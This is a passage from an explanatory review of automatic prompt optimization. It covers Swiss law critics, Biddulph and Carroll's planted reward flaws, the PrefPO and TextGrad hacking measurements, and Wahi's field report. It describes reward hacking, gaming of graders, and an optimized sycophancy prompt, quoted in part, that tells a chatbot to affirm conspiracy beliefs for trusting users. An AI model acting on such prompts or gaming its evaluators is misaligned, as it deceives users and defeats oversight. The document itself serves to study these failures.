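When the critic that helped refine the prompts also did the final grading, scores rose by 2.79 to 6.74 points out of 100. The gain was larger with the lenient critic for every target model. Elganayni and colleagues then had each critic grade the prompts refined with the other. The table gives each score, with the gain over the starting prompt in brackets.

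| Target model | Strict grader: starting prompt | Strict grader: refined with strict critic | Strict grader: refined with lenient critic | Lenient grader: starting prompt | Lenient grader: refined with strict critic | Lenient grader: refined with lenient critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.27 | 49.67 (+3.40) | 53.44 (+7.17) | 51.91 | 54.22 (+2.31) | 57.36 (+5.45) |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.78 | 58.57 (+2.79) | 59.28 (+3.50) | 60.99 | 61.99 (+1.00) | 65.19 (+4.20) |
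| gpt-oss-120b | 62.92 | 67.64 (+4.72) | 66.84 (+3.92) | 64.17 | 67.38 (+3.21) | 70.68 (+6.51) |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.61 | 62.58 (+5.97) | 68.67 (+12.06) | 63.00 | 68.77 (+5.77) | 69.74 (+6.74) |

All sixteen gains are positive, so every prompt still improved under the other critic. Prompts refined with the lenient critic gained 3.50 to 12.06 points under the strict one, while those refined with the strict critic gained only 1.00 to 5.77 under the lenient one. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that strict feedback makes prompts overfit to the critic, and they advise developers to refine with a lenient one.

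### From criticism to instruction

The strict critic mostly objected to content that answers should not have contained, and the optimizer turned these objections into prohibitions. Its prompt for Qwen3-32B includes the instruction "Exclude unmentioned factual elements" and a warning against procedural tangents. Other rules only make sense for a particular exam question. One requires the model to treat certain tax provisions as "unambiguous tax anchors for Kollektivgesellschaften" (general partnerships). The prompt for Qwen3-235B gives what it calls "defamation under Art. 303 StGB" as an example of a legal issue and prohibits diverting to two other articles of the criminal code.

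The same Qwen3-32B prompt recommends a framework of current state, goal definition and norm concept. Elganayni and colleagues regard this as invented legalese because it isn't a method for solving legal cases, but it more likely comes from the course on drafting legislation, where such steps would be normal. One of the 60 feedback questions came from that course, and the optimizer seems to have turned the course's method into a rule for all 60.

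The lenient critic tended to point out what was missing from answers, and its prompts mostly describe how to organise an answer. The gpt-oss-20b prompt has the model decide whether a question concerns Swiss law, a comparison between legal systems, or history and philosophy, then "Choose an Appropriate Structure". The gpt-oss-120b prompt is in German and sets out six parts, from an overview to a conclusion. Its "Flexibilitätsregel" (flexibility rule) lets the model skip any part the question doesn't need.

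Three of the eight prompts don't fit this contrast. The strict critic's prompt for gpt-oss-120b is quite general and also begins by identifying the type of question. The lenient critic's prompt for Qwen3-32B contains reminders from particular courses, such as combining copyright with data protection law. The lenient critic's prompt for Qwen3-235B is restrictive and tells the model to "Refrain from unnecessary elaboration, comparative law, or academic commentary" unless the question asks for it.

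These exceptions match the scores surprisingly well. Of the strict critic's four prompts, only the general one for gpt-oss-120b beat the lenient critic's version when the strict critic graded. The lenient critic's narrowest win under that grader came with its most case-specific prompt, and its largest gain came with the restrictive one. Whether a rule applies to many questions may therefore matter more than whether it permits or forbids something, though four pairs of prompts are too few to settle this.

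### Overfitting or a poor search

If strict feedback causes critic overfitting, the resulting prompts should show a smaller gain under a different judge. Their average gain did fall, from 4.22 points to 3.07. However, the two critics' points aren't exactly equivalent. When Fan and colleagues had both critics grade the same set of models, average scores ranged from 17.6 to 76.5 with DeepSeek-V3, the strict critic, and from 24.8 to 77.6 with Qwen3-32B, the lenient one. The lenient critic's range is slightly narrower, so the same improvement will tend to look smaller on its scale.

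Comparing two prompts under the same grader is safer. A prompt that had merely overfitted to the strict critic should do best when the strict critic grades. But even then, the lenient critic's prompt did better for three of the four target models, by 3.77, 0.71 and 6.09 points. For gpt-oss-120b it did worse by 0.80. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the differences of 0.71 and 0.80 may be chance. Averaged over the four models, the lenient critic's prompts led by 2.65 points when that critic graded and by 2.44 when the strict one did. If the prompts had overfitted to their own critics, the lead would be larger under the lenient critic, and it was larger by only 0.21 points.

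The average hides some variation between models. With gpt-oss-120b, each critic gave a higher score to the prompt it had helped refine, as expected from critic overfitting. With Qwen3-235B, the lenient critic's prompt scored higher under both critics, by less than a point under the lenient critic and by 6.09 points under the strict one.

The loop with the strict critic had a more basic problem. It didn't find the prompts that its own critic would have scored highest, although the other loop did. The grading prompt may explain why. It awards credit in proportion to how many of the reference answer's sub-points the response covers, so covering two out of four earns about half marks. A comment about an omission directly helps the optimizer gain those marks. A comment about irrelevant material mostly helps it avoid deductions, and a prompt full of prohibitions may also stop the model from mentioning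 something that would have earned credit.

Luck is another possible reason. Each combination of critic and target model had only one run, with one random seed. The search also kept only one prompt per round, so an unlucky choice early could affect every later version. The standard errors don't cover this kind of luck because they reflect only which test questions were sampled.

In one of the runs, Qwen3-32B was critic, optimizer and target model at once, and Fan and colleagues found that it overrates its own answers. This did not obviously inflate the results. The run's gain of 4.20 points was the smallest of the four with the lenient critic, and a constant bonus for the model's own answers would cancel out when two prompts from the run are compared. But one run can't rule out a bonus that grew as the prompt came to match the model's preferences, which would not cancel out.

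### A combined critic

LEXam's official grading takes the lowest of three judges' scores for each answer. Fan and colleagues chose the minimum because it agreed with human experts better than any single judge did. In a study of German law exams summarised by TaxProf Blog (2026), combining graders also raised agreement with experts, by up to 0.15 over the best single grader on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

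A minimum-score ensemble did badly, however, as a critic in the loop. When Elganayni and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-32B as the target model, the ensemble's own score rose only from 45.15 to 45.94. The lenient critic scored the resulting prompt 0.99 points higher than the starting prompt, and the strict critic scored it 0.78 points lower, the only loss in the experiment. The researchers attribute the poor result to conflicting feedback, since one judge's feedback can call for more material and another's for less. That is plausible, but using the minimum score also makes the search harder, because a change that raises one judge's score doesn't count unless it also raises the score from whichever judge was harshest on that answer.

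The ensemble's starting score is 45.15, more than ten points below the strict critic's 55.78 for the same prompt. So although the strict critic is strict on average, some other judge was harsher on many answers.

### Strictness is not a single trait

If a critic is equally strict with every prompt, its strictness doesn't change how the prompts rank, so it shapes a prompt through which faults it penalises and mentions. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B differ in which faults they penalise and mention, but also in size, developer and training. With only these two critics, the experiment can't show that leniency caused the difference between the prompts.

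A better test would vary one critic model's strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) show how to do this in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had ten models check answers to very hard questions against the known solutions, using grading prompts of different lengths. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3% in all 60 set-ups, but leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest grading prompt to 52.4% with the longest. The choice of model mattered even more. On questions where the judges almost all agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to expect these two models to give different feedback.

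Leniency also depends on the task. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI graders marked 977 Brazilian school essays. Their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, though their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Qwen3-32B was the lenient critic on Swiss law, but it marked these essays 55 points below the human reference and was also harsher than trained human raters on essays in English. Leniency can also change between versions of a model. Scores fell by 133 points between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet. Advice to refine with a permissive critic is therefore hard to follow without first testing the critic on the task.

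Sunkavalli also tried correcting each grader's average offset using 100 essays with human scores. This reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error was noise in the human scores, but much of it was disagreement about individual essays, which correcting an average can't remove. In a refinement loop, this kind of disagreement can change which prompt is selected.

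### Whether the answers improved

Nobody systematically graded the optimized answers by hand. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the starting prompt had kept the model from reaching the correct answer by restricting which law it could apply. All the improved answers were also longer. These ten questions were the most likely to show real progress, so they give little idea of how good a typical answer was.

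The two critics agreed that the prompts had improved, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they shared a grading prompt and a set of reference answers. Under that grading prompt, judges must penalise most additions to the reference answer unless they are certain that the material is correct and relevant. The human experts who tested LEXam's grading also saw this prompt, but their own summary of the rules included an instruction not to penalise legally sound additions. So when the strict critic objected to extra material, it may have been following its instructions and still have differed from the experts.

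Neither critic did well in that test. Fan and colleagues compared each AI judge with one of three experts at a time, counting how often the judge's score was closer than that expert's to the average of the other two experts' scores. Over 50 answers, DeepSeek-V3 won 57.3% of these comparisons and Qwen3-32B won 52.7%. A judge that gave every answer 3 out of 10 would have won 50.7%. The critic whose feedback led to the higher-scoring prompts matched the experts barely better than a constant score would.

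Both critics could also miss a fault that a person would notice at once. The starting prompt included an instruction to answer in the language of the question. The lenient critic's prompt for gpt-oss-20b requires German, although about 17% of the test questions are in English. The grading prompt doesn't mention language, so a model could follow this rule and answer an English question in German without losing points for it.

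## Rewards with a known flaw: the exploit appears in the prompt

In the Swiss law experiment, nobody could be sure which rules exploited a critic, because nobody knew exactly where either critic went wrong. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll removed this uncertainty by creating the flaws themselves. They designed three scoring rules that each rewarded something a developer wouldn't want, used GEPA to optimize prompts against them, and checked whether the resulting prompts described the exploit.

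Their interest in prompts came from a problem with training weights. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the *reward*, and a model that exploits a flaw in it is *reward hacking*. What the model learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers often try to catch reward hacking by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But some models write no reasoning, and even those that do can make a quick decision, such as whether to flatter someone, without mentioning it. Each chain of thought also covers only one input, so a strategy that the model uses only on rare inputs can go unnoticed for a long time.

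A refined prompt should be easier to check. The target model's weights don't change, so any new strategy has to come from the text.

### Three exploitable rewards

The first setting uses MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the intended goal is to answer them correctly. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. In one version, the hint is a fake Python script that appears to grade the model's answer. When a question has a hint, the reward goes to the hinted answer; otherwise, it goes to the correct one. The highest-reward strategy is therefore to follow the hint if there is one and to answer correctly if there isn't.

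Suppose a model knows the answer to 90% of the questions. If it ignores the hints, its accuracy is 90%, but it earns the reward on only about 45% of questions because correct answers earn nothing in the hinted half. If it follows the hints, it earns the reward on 95% of questions, but its accuracy falls to 45%.

The second setting, Targeted Sycophancy, is about telling people what they want to hear. Simulated users bring false or speculative ideas to a chatbot, which also sees "memories" of their earlier conversations. Some memories show a user who followed AI advice uncritically, and others show a sceptic. A good assistant would assess the idea the same way for both. The reward instead favours reinforcing the belief, but only when the user is trusting, so the model has an incentive to sort users by how easily they believe things. Biddulph and Carroll meant this setting to represent how training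 on user feedback can produce sycophancy.

In the third setting, Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases. ROCK leads to ROLL through "rock and roll", and ROLL leads to DICE through "roll the dice". The model also has to criticise its own chain, and the goal is a good chain with an honest critique. But the AI grader also reads the critique and can reject a link because the model pointed out a weakness in it, so the model scores best by declaring every link sound. This flaw is the least artificial of the three, because the critic in an ordinary refinement loop also reads whatever the target model writes, including any remarks about the quality of that writing.

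### A prompt for sceptics and believers

One of GEPA's prompts for the sycophancy setting describes the whole strategy, opening with the aim to "maximize reward" through commentary that "pivots entirely based on the user's history of trust or skepticism".

The model must first search the user's memories. A user who consults doctors or lawyers, cross-checks facts or follows regulations counts as "The Skeptic", for whom "Reality = Science/Materialism". A user who acts on advice "without review" or refuses to ask anyone else counts as "The Believer", for whom reality is "Conspiracy/Magic". The model then has to treat a Skeptic's suspicion as a delusion, a stress reaction or a cognitive error, and a Believer's as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech".

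The prompt then lists style rules, such as frequent bold type and no headings, and sets out a plan for the reply, from an empathetic greeting to a closing affirmation. It ends with two sample replies. In the first, a sceptic who thinks their tiles are tracking them is told that there is no scientific evidence for this, that the brain tends to find patterns in noise, and that a mental health professional could help. In the second, a believer is told that industrial surveillance is a documented reality and that manufacturers can embed trackers in materials. The believer is also advised to buy signal-blocking pouches and told, "You are not paranoid".

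Anyone who read this prompt would see the problem. Even the label "Conspiracy/Magic" marks the believer's version as false. The strategy was also clear in the target model's chain of thought when it followed prompts from this setting.

The prompts also showed that the optimizer had often narrowed a legitimate criterion. For sceptical users, the reward required the reply to "suggest talking to a human". The prompts often directed sceptics to mental health professionals, although suggesting a friend or a builder would also have met the criterion. A developer who saw only the scores would have missed this.

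### Prompts compared with chains of thought

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA's prompts with models that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. Among prompts that led to frequent exploitation, "a significant majority" described the exploit. In all three settings, trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy setting, for example, their reasoning only sometimes mentioned that they didn't believe the user's idea, and very rarely mentioned that their answer depended on how trusting the user was.

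Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that their settings favoured prompts. They chose exploits that a model can carry out without thinking them through in writing. Exploits in programming tasks usually require planning, so they tend to show up in the chain of thought.

The two rates also mean different things to a reviewer. A prompt is a single document that covers every input, whereas a trained model produces a new chain of thought for each input. If only 1% of those chains of thought mention the exploit, a reviewer who reads 300 of them still has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mention, assuming the mentions are independent. When a prompt causes the exploit without describing it, rereading the prompt doesn't help. The minority of high-exploitation prompts that did not describe the exploit is therefore a more serious gap than its size suggests. Running the optimizer several times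 would help, because another run might state the strategy more openly.

### Deleting the exploit

Text is also easier to edit than weights. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete only the exploitative instructions from each optimized prompt, which they call *sanitization*. In general, exploitation became less frequent, the flawed reward fell, and performance on the intended goal rose. The prompts' useful advice, such as how to find the best answer, survived the edit. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could do the same job, since each run of the optimizer produces only one prompt.

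The refinement loop would never have selected the sanitized prompt, because that prompt earns less reward. In the MMLU illustration, deleting the instruction to follow hints would cut the reward from 95% to about 45% while doubling accuracy. If a developer reran the loop with the same reward, the exploit would probably return. Repairing the reward is better, and an optimized prompt can show what needs repair. Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing stray hints from the MMLU questions and hiding the model's commentary from the Word Chain grader. These repairs would also benefit any model later trained on the same rewards.

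They also developed an automatic way to shorten prompts by removing text that doesn't contribute to the reward, which helps a reviewer see which text does. Shortening the sycophancy prompt removed the style rules, but also the lines that spelled out each stance, including the claim that the believer's suspicion is objectively true. The labels, the signs for recognising each kind of user and a few stock phrases were enough to produce the behaviour. The shortened prompt is still easy to understand, but the original's clearest statement of the exploit was unnecessary, so the reward didn't particularly favour including it.

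Biddulph and Carroll also sanitized this shortened version as an illustration. The remaining instructions were to answer that "There is no scientific evidence", to cite psychology, stress or fatigue, and to give professional-sounding advice such as "Seek therapy". These instructions work when every user brings a false or speculative idea. But a real chatbot will sometimes hear from a person whose ex-partner has hidden a tracker in their car, and a chatbot following the sanitized prompt would send that person to a therapist. Like the rule against answering "unknown" in the logic puzzles, the prompt works only while exceptions are rare.

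### Remnants that still cause the behaviour

Sanitization sometimes removed the main description of an exploit but left text that indirectly caused it. Exploitation then fell but didn't stop. Sample replies can cause an exploit this way, since a model can copy the behaviour in an example even if no rule describes it.

Other remnants are harder to recognise. In the MMLU setting, one prompt included the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the hint's answer more often when the hint was a fake grading script. In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The prompt for sceptics and believers has the same list of jargon in its rule about tone.

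These cases weaken the argument that a prompt has to reveal its strategy. The text has to *cause* the new behaviour, but it doesn't have to describe it. GEPA's prompts usually do describe it, because a language model writes them and the simplest way for it to get a behaviour is to ask for it. Other methods search for strings of tokens that produce a behaviour, and can end up with what looks like random text. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the optimizer to write that way. They also think a careful person could probably notice the odd passages that remain. This seems plausible for the logic engine, which is an odd thing to call a model that answers exam questions, but a list of technical terms under "Tone" would be much easier to miss.

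### Strategies that never reach the text

In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. This may be because some strategies are hard to put into words, or because GEPA makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones. The gap narrowed when Biddulph and Carroll showed GEPA examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This helped even when the examples left out that model's chain of thought, so the method could help explain a trained model whose reasoning is unreadable. But where a gap in reward remains, the prompt doesn't fully describe what the trained model learned.

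A prompt may also omit whatever the target model does anyway. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism, even before optimization. The model was already doing what the flawed reward function rewarded, so the optimized prompt didn't need to include it. Biddulph and Carroll had to change the request, asking the model to "list as many reasons as possible" why each phrase might be invalid. With that change, the model needed instructions in the prompt to use the exploit.

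This limit matters in practice because an optimized prompt mainly describes behaviour that the reward favours and the target model doesn't already show. If the model already flatters its users and the critic rewards flattery, the loop can produce a prompt that never mentions flattery. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with that prompt, even though the model's replies would still be flattering.

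Biddulph and Carroll planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for and could measure the intended goal directly. They had not yet shown that the approach works with realistic rewards. An outsider can also corrupt the feedback on purpose. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that manipulated feedback can steer an optimizer towards unsafe prompts, some of which openly set safety considerations aside.

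### Reading a prompt without knowing the flaw

A reviewer who knows nothing about the reward can still object to a plainly wrong instruction, such as one to sort users by gullibility. To spot other flaws, the reviewer needs to know something about the task. For example, the Swiss law prompt that required answers in German looks fine unless the reviewer knows that some of the questions are in English.

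The hardest exploits to recognize are those that require knowledge of the evaluator. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, where nobody planted a flaw, GEPA added a lesson for a statistics task that includes phrases the checking program looks for in the output, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL". Statistical software prints this line when it runs properly, so the lesson could be describing a successful run, but it could also lead the target model to print the line without doing the statistics. A reviewer who didn't know what the checker looks for would have no reason to consider the second possibility.

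A critic's tastes are even harder to spot. In the online shop, almost any reviewer would approve a rule to restate the customer's feelings. A reviewer might also approve the preamble of favoured terms in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, mistaking it for a formatting rule. Stricter reviewing brings false alarms. For example, an AI judge used by Singhal and colleagues flagged 12.8% of prompts that no optimizer had touched.

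Wahi writes that "readability does not make behavior transparent." A panel that reads a changed prompt can judge whether the text seems reasonable, but it must test the system's outputs to see whether the behaviour changed in the right way. Reading is still useful for deciding what to test. Few people would think to send a chatbot the same false belief from a trusting user and from a sceptical one, but the prompt for sceptics and believers makes that test obvious. Comparing the two replies would expose the exploit even if someone had deleted the instructions that describe it.

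## Prompts that satisfy the criteria and miss their purpose

Biddulph and Carroll's rewards favoured the wrong behaviour, but a sound criterion can also lead to a bad prompt. This happens when the optimizer, to make sure the target model passes, writes a stricter rule than the criterion requires. In one case, a request for at least 50 sentences became an instruction to write exactly 65. Singhal and colleagues, who call this *prompt hacking*, measured how often it happened with TextGrad and with their own method, PrefPO.

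### How PrefPO works

In each round, PrefPO's critic compares the outputs of two prompts from a pool, and the optimizer rewrites the losing prompt. The critic reads the outputs and a list of criteria, but not the prompts. The new version joins the pool, and the losing prompt stays in it. If the developer supplies only one prompt, a model writes a second before the first round.

After the last round, the program uses a separate grader's scores to choose which prompt to return. In the main experiments, GPT-4o was the target model and GPT-5 was both critic and optimizer.

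The critic is not given the prompts, so it can detect an excessive rule only if the rule makes the output do worse on the listed criteria, but such rules usually make the output do better.

### 148 hard instructions

The hacking measurements come from IFEval-Hard, a set of short writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. Singhal and colleagues built it from an existing benchmark, IFEval, by keeping the 148 of its 541 tasks that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each task is its own prompt, so they ran 148 separate optimizations of 15 rounds each. A rewritten prompt counted as a success only if all 20 of its outputs passed the check.

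TextGrad succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks and PrefPO on 82.4%, which is effectively a tie given margins of error of about 6 points. GEPA isn't in the comparison because it optimizes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), and here the methods had to improve the user's message.

With such clear criteria, the critic picked the better-performing prompt 82% of the time, counting ties as correct. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, it had no answer key and had to work out which answers were right. There it picked the better prompt only 42% to 54% of the time, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy.

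Requiring 20 passes in a row makes a safety margin valuable. Suppose a model asked for at least 50 sentences writes 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. About 84% of its outputs pass, but the chance that 20 in a row pass is only 3%. If the prompt asks for 65 sentences and the outputs average 65 with the same standard deviation, that chance rises above 99%. The averages and standard deviation are invented, but TextGrad did change 50 to 65. The person who wanted at least 50 sentences would have accepted 52 or 80, but now gets about 65 whether or not the subject needs them. The margin wasn't necessary, because a variant of PrefPO kept the original wording and also passed every time.

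In another example, the user asked for a newspaper ad template for a dog cage, in under 200 words, with the word "unfortunately" appearing three to five times. The rewritten prompt set a limit of 150 words, required "unfortunately" exactly three times, and ruled it out at the start of a sentence, where most people would put it. An ad that follows these rules passes the check easily, but the template is more awkward than the one the user asked for.

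### What the hacking judge counted

Singhal and colleagues counted such cases by having another model judge each prompt alongside its criteria, taking the majority of three verdicts. The judge's instructions define hacking as adding unnecessarily restrictive constraints to make an output more likely to satisfy the criteria. Only constraints on structure or format count, and suggestions don't. For example, a prompt may suggest aiming for 950 words when the minimum is 900, as long as it keeps 900 as the actual minimum.

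The table also includes PrefPO-Minimal, which adds one line telling the optimizer to make minimal changes.

| Prompts | All 20 outputs pass | Length (original = 1) | Flagged for hacking | Quality according to an AI judge (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not reported | 1 | 12.8% | 5.50 |
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 14.7 | 86% | 2.76 |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 4.7 | 37% | 5.16 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7% | 2.2 | 31% | 5.26 |

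The flags on original prompts are false alarms. In one case, the judge flagged the sentence "Make sure the response is in English" in a request for start-up ideas, although none of the criteria concerned language. If the judge raised false alarms equally often on all prompts and missed no real hacks, the true hacking rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO.

But the judge has more text to flag in a longer prompt. If every stretch of text as long as the original had the same 12.8% chance of a flag, the judge would flag 87% of prompts at TextGrad's average length, 47% at PrefPO's and 26% at PrefPO-Minimal's. This calculation is crude, but the results are close enough to the real figures to suggest that TextGrad's prompts contain more hacks mainly because they are longer. The calculation can't show how many of the extra flags are false alarms.

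The boundary between a hack and a legitimate constraint is also debatable. Singhal and colleagues used the dog-cage prompt as a worked example for the judge, and in their model answer they count the 150-word limit as a hack. But according to the prompt, the template has to stay under 200 words after someone fills in the blanks. It has eight blanks of up to five words each, so a 150-word limit leaves about the right amount of room. No similar reason justifies the rule about using "unfortunately" exactly three times.

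No person checked the judge's verdicts on hacking. Its three votes were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right. Singhal and colleagues also tuned the judge and built PrefPO, the method that came out ahead, but they published the judge's full instructions and reported that TextGrad had the slightly higher task score. A few doubtful verdicts could not explain a gap of 49 points, though the exact rates depend heavily on one model and one definition of hacking.

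The judge didn't read any outputs either. Its figures show how many prompts contain excessive rules, but nobody measured how much worse the resulting ads and essays were. A second judge with the same criteria wouldn't help, because the outputs do satisfy them. Someone would have to compare the outputs with the original request.

### Long prompts and repeated text

One task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with the exact line "Is there anything else I can help with?" The original prompt passed in 80% of runs, while PrefPO's 350-character version and TextGrad's 4,002-character version both passed every time. TextGrad's version bans quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions, accented letters and titles anywhere in the output, so the poem can't use words like "I'm" or "café". Some of these rules probably began as criticism of an output that had put the last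 line in quotation marks.

Sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, the company behind PrefPO, rated prompts for ten of the tasks without knowing which method had written them. They scored readability, maintainability and whether the requirements were at the right level of detail. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60. However, the raters agreed with each other only slightly better than chance (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and each prompt had just three ratings. They didn't rate the prompts for hacking, so their scores don't support the 86% and 37% figures. The rubric also deducts points for "do not" clauses and self-checks, so it was bound to penalise TextGrad's style of prompt.

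Singhal and colleagues also tested the optimizers on nine reasoning tasks with answer keys. TextGrad's prompts reached almost 10,000 characters on some of these tasks. MIPROv2, an optimizer from the DSPy framework, produced prompts with up to 34% repetition, measured as the share of three-word sequences that occur more than once. MIPROv2 can put up to eight worked examples in a prompt, and examples in a shared format repeat phrases, so this figure may be a poor measure of repetition in its instructions.

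Prompt growth can be useful. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from deliberately bad prompts on seven benchmarks, including one that told the model to refuse to answer. The average prompt grew from 214 to 1,878 characters while accuracy rose from 31.1% to 70.9%. Much of the added text was clearly useful, since the starting prompts lacked even basic information about the task.

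Still, GEPA's prompts could have been shorter. When Liu and colleagues added a length limit and a request for compact prompts, the average length fell to 1,171 characters and average accuracy was unchanged at 71.0%. The limit was supposed to be 1.2 times the starting length, but most prompts ended up well above it. Accuracy fell sizeably only on HotpotQA, from 44.0% to 39.8%, as the prompt shrank from 2,845 to 751 characters. That result comes from a single run on 500 questions, so the drop may be partly chance. Liu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival to GEPA, argue that a limit alone doesn't separate essential rules from redundant ones. The HotpotQA result fits this, but the unchanged average suggests that GEPA's prompts usually contained plenty of redundant text.

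The useful additions tend to come early. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), most of the improvement on HotpotQA came in the first few revisions. The score then stayed fairly flat while the prompt kept growing. On IFEval-Hard, both TextGrad and PrefPO reached about 90% of their final score by round five of fifteen. Stopping then would have avoided a lot of text but lowered the final score by a few points.

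A developer can also ask for shorter prompts, as PrefPO-Minimal does with one extra line. That line halved the prompts' length but lowered the hacking rate only from 37% to 31%. The task score also fell, from 82.4% to 75.7%, so some of the omitted text may have been useful, although the margins of error overlap.

### Whether comparing outputs prevents hacking

Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons for PrefPO's advantage. Comparing two outputs may be easier for a critic than assessing one alone, which could lead to more careful edits. And since PrefPO rewrites only the losing prompt, its changes have fewer chances to build on each other. They present both as hypotheses, and none of their experiments distinguishes between them.

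The number of rewrites could explain most of the difference in length. TextGrad rewrites the same prompt fifteen times in succession, so its fifteen versions are on average eight rewrites from the original. PrefPO spreads its fifteen rewrites over a growing pool. If every prompt in the pool is equally likely to lose, the average one at the end is only about 2.4 rewrites from the original, counting the second version written at the start. TextGrad's prompts grew by 13.7 times their original length and PrefPO's by 3.7 times, or about 1.7 original lengths per rewrite for TextGrad and 1.5 for PrefPO. PrefPO's individual edits therefore don't look much more careful.

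This estimate assumes that the published average for TextGrad covers all fifteen versions, so a direct test would be better. PrefPO's code has a suitable option, in which the new prompt replaces the losing one and the pool stays at two. The critic would still compare outputs, but each prompt would go through seven or eight rewrites. If the prompts stayed short, the comparison would be the reason. Singhal and colleagues say only that this option was much less effective, and give no figures for length or hacking.

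There is also evidence that comparisons are easier to game than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that an AI judge had liked less in each pair and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. Judges then switched to the altered answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each separately. The judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion weights, so GPT-5 may be harder to mislead. The study also doesn't show that TextGrad's feedback is more reliable than PrefPO's, because TextGrad's critic writes comments instead of giving scores.

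Its results on ties apply more directly to PrefPO. Using simplified IFEval tasks, Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs of answers that followed all the formatting instructions equally well. Judges that scored the answers separately gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. Judges that compared them declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed ties.

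PrefPO's critic has to name one output as better, so it can't declare a tie. Even when both outputs meet every criterion, it has to find fault with one of them, and the optimizer then rewrites a prompt that was already working. Xu and colleagues' experiments with feedback on correct answers suggest that this can do harm. The critic may well choose based on style, such as a more confident tone. The optimizer would then add an instruction to sound confident, which the hacking judge would not count because it looks only for restrictions on structure and format.

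## An optimizer that learned its critic's vocabulary: failures in production

At least one optimizer in commercial use has learned to use wording that its critic scores highly. Vansh Wahi, an AI research engineer, describes the case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on months of automatic prompt refinement for contract analysis, compliance review and code review. Wahi lists eleven ways the evaluation went wrong. Some were biases of the AI judge, while others came from the scoring software, the reference answers or agents that cheated. Wahi worked alone, came across these failures while pursuing other goals and can't release the systems, so the report is good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

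### The rules for changing a prompt

Wahi's response was PROCTOR, a system that separates proposing a change from approving it. An orchestrator runs the tests, stores the current prompt, and is the only component that can edit the prompt or use tools. Three AI models receive only the text that the orchestrator passes to them: a critic that diagnoses why outputs failed, an optimizer that drafts a change to the prompt, and an auditor that reviews the draft. The scores come from the test suite, where an AI judge separate from the critic assesses the target model's outputs.

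A change has to get through three steps.

1. The orchestrator runs mechanical checks. It rejects a draft that adds more than one example, edits more than two instructions (five if the critic has called for a restructuring), tells the target model to read files or run commands, or breaks the required format.
2. The auditor considers whether the change would help on unseen cases, fits the rest of the prompt, is concise, and asks for something the target model can do. If the auditor rejects the draft, the optimizer can revise it, up to a limit of three attempts.
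3. The orchestrator applies the change and reruns the tests. If the pass rate falls, it restores the old prompt.

The auditor can't overrule a failed mechanical check. The order also saves money, because the first step costs almost nothing and the last is by far the most expensive. In one run with 100 test cases, the critic, optimizer and auditor used about 15,000 tokens between them, while the tests used about 45 million.

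### Preferred phrases instead of better findings

The wording problem began with a judge that compared the target model's explanation of each contract defect with a single reference explanation. In one services agreement, the target model flagged a revenue target because the contractor had no control over revenue. In the reference explanation, the clause was also invalid, but because it belonged in a different type of contract. Both explanations are reasonable, but the judge failed the target model's version because it lacked a standard phrase.

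The optimizer then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a rigid preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the target model became no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi writes that nothing in the history of changes had pointed the optimizer to the judge's keywords.

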